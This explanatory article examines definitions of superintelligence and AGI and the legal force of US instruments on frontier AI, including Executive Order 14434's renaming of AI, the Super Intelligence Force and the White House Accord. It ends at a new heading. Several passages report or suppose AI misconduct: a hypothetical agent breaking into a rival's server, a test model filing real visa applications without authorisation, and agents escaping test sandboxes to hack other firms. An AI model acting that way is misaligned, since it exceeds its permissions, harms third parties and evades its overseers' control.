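# Government statements on superintelligence and the legal limits on frontier AI

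## What is superintelligence, and what makes a limit on AI legally binding?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For a long time, mainly philosophers and computer scientists used the word, but superintelligence has since become a company goal. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that in June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described his firm as a superintelligence research company before anything else. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump used the word at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, and that two members of Congress unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence the same week.

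A leader's statement about superintelligence can leave everyone free to build it, while a law that never uses the word can still limit AI developers. Readers need some technical and legal terms to distinguish such statements from legal limits.

### Superintelligence, AGI and frontier models

Most definitions of superintelligence go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would run on (a computer, a network of computers, even cultured brain tissue). He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no single human can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain in many fields, such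 as real-time conversation.

Later writers have mostly kept the breadth of this definition but disagreed about how far a superintelligence must exceed humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires it to outperform large groups of human experts. The report imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than they did, and faster. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. Another definition, one of several collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), requires a superintelligence to exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds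 a mouse.

These differences would matter in a statute, because a court applying a ban on superintelligence would have to choose between the definitions. A system that outperformed every individual scientist in every field, but not a well-run research institute, would meet Bostrom's definition but not yet the one used by Genewein and colleagues.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sits lower on the same scale, at about human level, and its definitions also differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the term "frustratingly nebulous" and propose defining it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of their thinking. They score ten abilities equally, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Genewein and colleagues use the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks as the threshold. OpenAI's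 charter, quoted by Kolt, uses an economic definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports from December 2024 cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is an odd measure of intelligence, but it makes some sense as a contract term because accountants can estimate it.

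A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The term compares existing models with one another, not with humans, so there will always be frontier models, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. Superintelligence is still hypothetical. Sources disagree about whether AGI is too. Roll Call called it theoretical in September 2026, while Kolt cites a *Nature* article from earlier that year whose title calls the evidence for human-level AI "clear".

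Legislators can already write rules for frontier models because these models exist. They often identify the models by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can count before anyone knows what a model can do. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a somewhat different definition, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), broad training data and a wide range of applications, which also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Examples included help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards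 against such uses. The definition lost its legal force when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### What US law means by artificial intelligence

The definition that survived, which Congress wrote in a 2020 statute on federal AI research (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)), is far wider. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options for information or action. The definition's first sentence matches, almost word for word, one in a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces.

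An ordinary junk-mail filter passes this test. It reads incoming messages, holds a statistical model of what junk looks like, and decides which folder each message goes to. A route planner and a program that scores loan applications also pass. A frontier model that writes software for hours passes on the same terms, because the definition has no threshold for computation, generality or danger. Another paragraph of the same section describes machine learning as one "application" of artificial intelligence. On a natural reading, this means programs that learn nothing can also count. The definition doesn't cover all software, though, since it excludes programs such as a pocket calculator's, which build no model of anything they perceive.

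By itself the definition imposes no duty on anybody. It fixes the meaning of a word for one chapter of the Code, and other instruments then borrow it, as Biden's order did and as Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 did after it. But a legislator who borrows it and stops there has written a rule for mail filters. Any rule meant for frontier models alone needs a second test on top. (Since 29 September 2026 federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" for what statutes call artificial intelligence, a change of label that leaves the statutory definition as it was.)

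### Six instruments and a break-in

A limit on AI is legally binding when an authority can enforce a duty or prohibition against a named class of persons, by imposing a penalty or issuing an order when it is breached. The means leaders and legislators use to set limits differ greatly in force. In roughly increasing order, they are a speech, a voluntary commitment (a public promise that no statute requires), an executive order (a US president's directive to federal agencies), a contract, a statute and a treaty. The force of each depends on whom it binds, what it requires or prohibits, who enforces it, and what the penalty is.

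| Instrument | Whom it binds | To do what | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None in law |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, in reputation only | Whatever it promised, in its own wording | Customers, press, investors | Lost trust |
| Executive order | Federal agencies and officials | Carry out the president's instructions within existing law | The president | Dismissal |
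| Contract | The parties | Perform the agreed terms | The other party, through a court or arbitrator | Damages, termination |
| Statute | Every person in the class it names | Meet the duty or respect the ban | Prosecutors, agencies, sometimes private claimants | Fines, prison, damages, court orders |
| Treaty | The states that join it | Keep its terms, often by passing laws at home | Other states, occasionally an international court | Countermeasures, loss of the treaty's benefits |

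In a hypothetical case, a retailer rents an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction) from a frontier developer and asks it to find out what a rival shop charges. The agent finds a password, logs in to the rival's private server and copies the price list. Nobody at the retailer or the developer told it to do this, and the rival never gave permission.

Suppose the president had declared the week before that AI must never break into computers. Neither the rival nor a prosecutor could bring a case based on the speech. Suppose instead that the developer had publicly promised to test its agents for this behaviour and hold back any that showed it. The rival still could not sue over the promise itself, and the developer could reword it at any time. If the promise misled customers, consumer-protection law may apply, but any penalty would come from that law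 rather than from the promise.

An executive order might tell a federal department to study AI break-ins, or tell all departments to stop buying agents that commit them. The departments would have to obey, but the order would bind the developer only where a statute already gave the president power over it. Biden's 2023 order, for example, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report to the government. Outsiders also cannot sue to make an agency follow such an order if it has the usual closing clause. Executive Order 14179, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section, creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government or anyone else. The next president can also revoke an order immediately.

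A contract does bind the developer. If the developer promised the retailer that the agent would stay inside systems it had permission to use, the retailer can claim damages for its losses from the break-in. If the contract made the retailer responsible for supervising the agent, the developer may instead have a claim against the retailer. The rival usually can't recover anything under either version because it isn't a party to the contract.

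The rival's own position changes only with a statute. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act applies to everyone, and prosecutors enforce it with fines and prison. But they would have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access, and it is unclear who did, since the retailer wanted a list of prices and the developer wanted a useful product. If an employee watched the agent log in and let it carry on, there may be a defendant. If nobody was watching, there quite possibly isn't one. The rival has better prospects with a civil claim for carelessness, which doesn't require intention, but it would still have to show what a careful developer or retailer would have done differently. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) places the hardest questions of liability in cases like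 this, where a system operates beyond the control or direction of its user.

A treaty is the least direct legal limit on an AI developer. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States has joined, requires its members to criminalize intentional unauthorized access to computer systems. This obligation is binding, but states owe it to one another, so the rival cannot invoke it against the developer. The convention reaches companies through the statutes that states pass to fulfil it.

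### Process, use and the system itself

Binding rules also differ in what they regulate. A rule about process governs how the developer works, such as whether it tested the agent for break-ins before release, recorded the results and reported them to a regulator. A developer can comply fully with such a rule and still sell an agent that breaks into computers. A rule about use, such as the ban on computer intrusion, governs what people do with an AI system or any other tool. A rule about the system limits what the system is able to do (its capabilities) or what it actually does (its conduct). In the invented case, this would be the most direct kind of rule, forbidding any AI agent to enter a computer without the owner's permission.

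Rules of this last kind are rare, mainly because law addresses persons and an AI system is not one. Lawyers distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which hold neither. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveyed how current law classifies AI systems and found that it treats them as objects everywhere. *Operational Agency* (2026) states that AI is property, bears no duties and so incurs no direct liability. When an object does harm, the law looks for a subject behind it. For example, a dog's owner is liable for a bite because owners know that dogs bite. This approach is harder to apply to an AI agent that improvises a way into a server, and Alexander and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap" where a highly autonomous object causes harm but cannot be held responsible. The law of agency, under which an employer can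 answer for an employee, does not straightforwardly fill the gap, because there is what Kolt calls an apparent consensus that AI agents are not "agents" in the common-law sense.

The law has long treated companies as persons, although they are not human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that corporate responsibility stays tied to identifiable humans, who can be deterred by a fine, whereas an AI system has no body or feelings through which a punishment could work. The same article cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's warning that algorithms might operate through legal entities beyond the effective reach of regulation. Alexander and colleagues think legal personhood may one day suit some very advanced, human-like systems because it would make the law more coherent. For the systems of 2025, they agree with most scholars that personhood would do more harm than good.

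A law can address what AI systems do without treating them as legal persons by placing duties on their developers. California and New York have done a version of this. Kolt notes that their frontier-AI statutes list among a model's risks conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The duties under these statutes fall on the developer. A law could go further and forbid developers to build or release any system with a given capability, which is how a ban on superintelligence would have to work. Such a ban would be hard to apply because someone would have to determine, before the system exists or at least before its release, whether it will cross a line that researchers draw in different places.

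Some lawyers would rather place legal duties on the AI agent itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if humans performed them, and want designers to build agents that refuse. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that telling AIs to follow the law is at present like telling cows or rocks to follow it, because no law applies to them. The paper proposes making agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. The agent in the price-list case would then have broken a law that applied to it, and its designers would have had a definite standard to train it to meet. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the premise laudable but doubts that it can be engineered, because the behaviour of a deep-learning system does not reduce to fixed rules in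 the way that conventional code does. A legislature could therefore impose the duty well before anyone knew how to build an agent that reliably obeyed it.

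## What has the US president said and ordered about superintelligence?

President Trump's second administration began its AI policy by removing rules. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order, which places no duty on AI companies, makes it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told his advisers to write an action plan for achieving this, and told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that conflicted with this policy.

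The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its signatories (science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and national security adviser Marco Rubio) wrote in an introduction, which Chiang has reposted online, that the "AI race is America's to win". The plan consists of recommendations to the federal government. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists several, including removing regulations, taking a state's AI rules into account when awarding federal money, and reviewing past actions of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. The plan also backs national-security assessments of AI models, research into how models work inside, and measures against biological threats, but it does not propose limits on what developers can build.

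### From a speech to a policy

All of these documents used the term "artificial intelligence". Trump proposed a different one in his September 2026 speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, as Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). He was proposing a new name for existing technology, which is a separate matter from whether to build a machine that outthinks humanity. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

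On 29 September, about a week after the speech, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House and signed an executive order on AI's name. He told reporters that artificial intelligence was "like fake news" and that the technology was far bigger than the internet, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'* quotes him calling the technology "maybe the biggest thing there's ever been".

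Public opinion probably had much to do with the timing. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the new name as an attempt to improve the image of AI, which many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

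Trump has mostly dismissed the idea that AI is dangerous. He has called warnings about it a "hoax" several times, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. When Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to pace their work because people might lose control of AI, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns. But at a rally in Bullhead City, Arizona, in mid-October, he said that somebody had to keep an eye on AI because it might become too super, according to Kazpravda.kz's Russian-language report *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»*. That remark is closer to the usual worry about superintelligence than anything in his orders, but he didn't propose anything to address it.

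He has been much firmer about what the technology should be called. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that he named no penalty.

### What Executive Order 14434 requires

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", published at 91 Fed. Reg. 63129, has four sections.

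Section 1 gives Trump's reasons. He argues that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that as they improve they "increasingly represent" a new era of Super Intelligence. The section includes no test or measurement for checking this. It describes the technology's opportunities as limitless, and no section mentions risk or safety. Section 1 also sets the policy that the executive branch will use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" and "will not acknowledge" the older terms "in any applicable setting".

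Section 2 requires agencies to use the new terms in letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Agencies need not alter existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. For example, a contract that a department signed in August 2026 can keep the term "artificial intelligence".

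The phrase "will not acknowledge" is harder to apply. Read literally, it might let an official ignore a company's letter because it used the term "AI". An agency would probably need another legal ground to reject a filing over the term, because the order must operate consistently with existing law. Arnold & Porter still advise companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, and add that a company citing an existing statute or contract may want to keep the original wording.

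Section 3 defines Super Intelligence the same way 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) defines artificial intelligence, so the term covers even simple systems such as junk-mail filters. Section 1 justifies the name by pointing to the most advanced systems in the world.

Trump evidently regarded this definition as a stopgap. Section 3 also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president draft legislation for a new federal definition reflecting the capabilities described in section 1. Kratsios had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, propose matching changes to other statutes, and recommend any further presidential action. By early December there was no public sign that he had delivered the draft. He may have delivered it privately, since, as Arnold & Porter point out, the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public.

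Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and a change could affect other laws that borrow it. If Congress narrowed the term to frontier models, those laws might no longer cover simpler programs, such as one that scores loan applications. Under a broader definition, companies that have never thought of their software as AI might have new duties. Courts would also find it hard to apply a definition based on section 1. Judges can determine how much computation a developer used in training, but it is unclear how they would decide whether a program "amplifies human ingenuity".

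Section 4 contains the usual closing clauses, including one that stops anyone from suing to enforce the order. The law firm Arnold & Porter concludes that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligation on private parties and sets no penalties.

Most government agencies have complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, announced it was updating its communications. The Departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security rewrote their websites, though the old name still appears in places, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), which relays an article in *The Atlantic*. In November the Pentagon renamed its digital technology and AI office. Trump himself sometimes forgets to use the new term, and said "AI" in an interview in October.

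### Can the securities regulator make the term compulsory?

On 28 November, the deadline for the new definition, Trump brought up the name again, annoyed that Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*, he asked someone to correct her and announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory".

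IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* points out that the post did not explain who would have to use the term or how Atkins would make them use it. The SEC regulates securities markets and what public companies tell investors. It could perhaps object to wording in the annual report of Bream's employer, but it has no general power over what a television presenter says on air.

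Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details of any plan, according to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. According to the report, SEC staff could issue guidance, or look for the old term in company filings and ask companies to explain why they used it. One of the SEC's statutes also lets it define terms and tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, and the SEC would have to weigh the rule's costs to companies against its benefits. The benefit to investors is hard to see, because the new term currently means the same as the old one.

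A company could also challenge such a rule under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. 72news.ru mentions a 2015 ruling in which an appeals court held that the SEC could not force companies to use particular wording. This is almost certainly *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, about minerals from war zones in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court struck down a requirement that companies say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". William Birdthistle, who once ran the SEC's investment management division, doubts that the SEC could enforce the new term even with every tool it has.

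By early December there was no public sign of a proposed rule, but the SEC was already using the term. On 9 November its chairman, Atkins, closed a roundtable on machine-understandable data "in the age of super intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026). According to 72news.ru's account of an article in *The Atlantic*, the term is more likely to become a test of loyalty than a legal requirement. Some executives have adopted it without any rule. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI, and Musk corrected himself after saying "AI" at a White House event.

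### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after he and six company leaders signed the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on frontier models. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the SEC during Trump's first term. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

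The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in Super Intelligence. It is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

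The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The period began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, and ends on 12 February 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At that meeting the members agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third subject suggests that the government is at least looking at whether developers can control their systems. But by the White House's account, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules. The Force is expected to look for improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers, according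 to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

Its first public demand on developers followed an incident at Anthropic. During testing, the company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

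The Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". They put Michael in charge of designing a system for companies to report break-ins, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems to the government. On 16 October, three agencies published voluntary advice on how companies can prepare for incidents and handle them: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, NIST and the National Security Agency.

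The Force is not a regulator, despite the phrase "will not be tolerated". Trump created it by announcement, and no statute empowers it to demand documents, fine a company or stop a training run. If a developer waited three months to report that its agent had broken into a server, any penalty for the delay would have to come from another law. The Force's members do have powers through their own jobs. Ferguson's agency can bring cases against companies that deceive their customers, and Michael's department buys AI systems and can negotiate terms with suppliers. A company that depends on federal contracts might well comply without asking whether it had to. Hoefer sees value in reporting because regulators and companies can deal with harms more easily when they work from the same facts. Without a duty to report, their record will be incomplete, and the missing incidents may be the ones that most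 embarrassed the developer.

The Department of Justice, which can prosecute, has set up its own task force. A memorandum of 13 October, which the department published on 5 November, directs the task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities, act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the expected targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Developers could fall into the last category if they broke an existing law, but the memorandum creates no new offence.

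In early December, government officials met AI companies. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they discussed deadlines for carrying out the Accord, which remains voluntary.

### The case for being first

The administration's main argument against new limits is competition, above all with China. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* repeats that remark and the administration's claim that excessive regulation could make the United States less competitive against China. Anyone who favours limits in one country has to address the risk that, if only American developers had to slow down, Chinese ones would overtake them and gain military and economic advantages that no American law could reverse.

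The argument is stronger against a halt to frontier training than against lighter rules. Requiring developers to report a break-in within a day would do little to determine who builds the most capable model, and the Force itself wants immediate reports from every developer. Being first also protects a country only if its own developers can control what they build, and Amodei and others doubt that they can. Amodei has not rejected the idea of a race, and after the White House lunch he said that the country could "win safely". The administration has also discussed AI safety with China.

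A second argument concerns the cost of compliance. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described the United States as being in a race with adversaries and objected that companies might have to comply with 50 different sets of state rules. This would be particularly hard for start-ups, which have few lawyers. But the problem he describes is conflicting rules, and a single federal rule would solve it as well as having no rules would. The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), goes further and presents removing regulation as an achievement in itself. So does the order it accompanied, Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence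 Innovation and Security*. In that order, Trump attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", although he concedes that advanced AI also raises new national security considerations.

The third consideration is the speed of change. The White House wanted the new definition to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. A legal threshold that singles out the most capable models one year may catch ordinary ones two years later, but lawmakers can let an agency update it. Rapid progress is also a reason to act early, because if a legislature waits for the technology to settle, the systems it wanted to limit may already be in use.

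### One term for two things

After the SEC post, Billy Binion of the magazine *Reason* criticized the renaming, comparing Trump to the progressives whom conservatives accuse of policing language, IBTimes UK reports. The more serious complaint for anyone following AI policy is that the term already had a different meaning. Researchers had reserved it for Bostrom's hypothetical intellect, but the federal government now applies it to all AI. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes Trump as trying to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

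The same sentence can therefore be true in only one of the two senses. When Trump says that America leads the world in Super Intelligence, he is making a plausible claim about its current AI industry, but a reader who knows the older meaning might think he was announcing that American companies had built a superintelligence. Similarly, an official who says that the government supports the safe development of Super Intelligence may mean better hospital software, while a listener may reasonably hear support for building machines that surpass humanity.

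The word "superintelligence" was already losing its precision before Trump used it, since OpenAI had applied it to its own business. The order does limited legal damage because it changes no statute.

Federal agencies must call ordinary AI "Super Intelligence", which makes it harder for officials to discuss superintelligence in the older sense. Congress can define the term however it likes in a bill to ban superintelligence, but an agency commenting on that bill would need another term for what it prohibits.

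## Does the White House Accord bind the companies that signed it?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not legally binding on the six companies that signed it. No statute requires them or anyone else to follow it, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring it. A company that breaks it could still end up in court, because a broken public promise can mislead customers or investors, and because judges sometimes decide how careful a company was by comparing it with the rest of its industry.

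Trump and the companies' leaders signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies' signatories: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia (which makes most of the chips that train frontier models), Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding".

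### Four layers and one "will"

The Accord fits on one page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that the signatories want each company to have:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company also ensures that its models do not hack into technical systems.
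2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Almost all of the Accord concerns process. A developer could monitor its models, hire an auditor, brief its board and still train a model as capable as it liked. Only the clause about hacking describes how the models themselves must behave. If a legislature enacted that clause with a penalty, it would be close to the kind of direct rule that the law mostly lacks.

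The accord's wording is softer than a law's would be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. He writes that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove them false. For example, a company with no auditor can still believe it should have one.

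Martin finds the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". That promise may matter more to the companies than to the public. Competitors who meet to agree on how they run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers could work together on safety. The text contains no waiver, but Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would tolerate such meetings.

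The accord's firmest sentence on the controls themselves comes last. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the six signatories as writing that, whether or not the law requires these steps, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a promise about their own companies rather than an opinion about what companies in general should do, but it has no date. Just before it, the signatories write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they don't promise to support any bill that would do so.

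AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* counts 308 words in the Accord and finds no enforcement mechanism, deadline or named auditor. The government does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, notes in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the signatories left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The signatories do not promise to publish their audits, and the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, so a developer could fail its audit without anyone outside finding out.

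### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Accord resembles a set of commitments that President Biden obtained in July 2023 from seven companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, as the White House (2023) announced. All fifteen companies promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, using outside experts as well as their own staff, to protect their models from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could do and where they fell short. The Accord contains no equivalent promise of public reporting.

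The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The 2026 signatories said only that codification may make sense over time. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told David Sanger that its drafters knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) credits the new agreement with one advance, a commitment to embed outside experts in the development process. However, the agreement's published wording mentions only an external auditor or evaluator. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators separately, two weeks earlier.

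At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made stronger written commitments than those in the Accord. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before training, during training and at deployment, and to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that the pledge could lead companies to abandon models they could not build or deploy safely. The Accord contains no promise to stop. It asks companies to remedy any issues they identify, but does not specify what they should do about a problem they can't fix.

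Companies kept these promises unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security and sensibly not disclosed it, but customers could not tell them apart from companies with none.

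The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, lists 12 companies with such policies, fewer than had signed. A published policy doesn't guarantee safe conduct. Sanger writes that the early-warning systems built in recent years "clearly failed, by the accounting of the companies themselves" in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from isolated test environments and hacked into other companies.

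### The December deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force took up the Accord at its first meeting in October. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said the members had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing it, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

The six companies agreed to dates on 3 December, when their representatives met members of the Force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's statement. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* credits the same report to Reuters. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent committee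 meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

Technical controls, the part of the Accord that might stop a model from breaking into something, have the loosest schedule. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes the White House statement at greater length. By 31 December the companies are to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for controls that monitor the alignment of their models in critical areas. That deadline applies only to the announcement. An auditor hired in December will be able to examine the controls a company already has, but may have to wait for the new ones.

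At least some signatories probably had gaps in the four layers, or had arrangements that did not match the Accord's terms. The Accord gave them until the end of the year to form a team and hire an auditor, and companies that already had suitable ones would hardly need that long. This counts against a common criticism, made by AI Central, that the Accord required nothing new of the signatories because they all had the four layers in September.

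Whatever their weaknesses, the dates make the promise easier to test, because people can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor but can't check whether it believes it should have one. This matters in law because most ways of enforcing a voluntary promise require showing that somebody made a definite statement that was false.

### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

#### Deceiving customers

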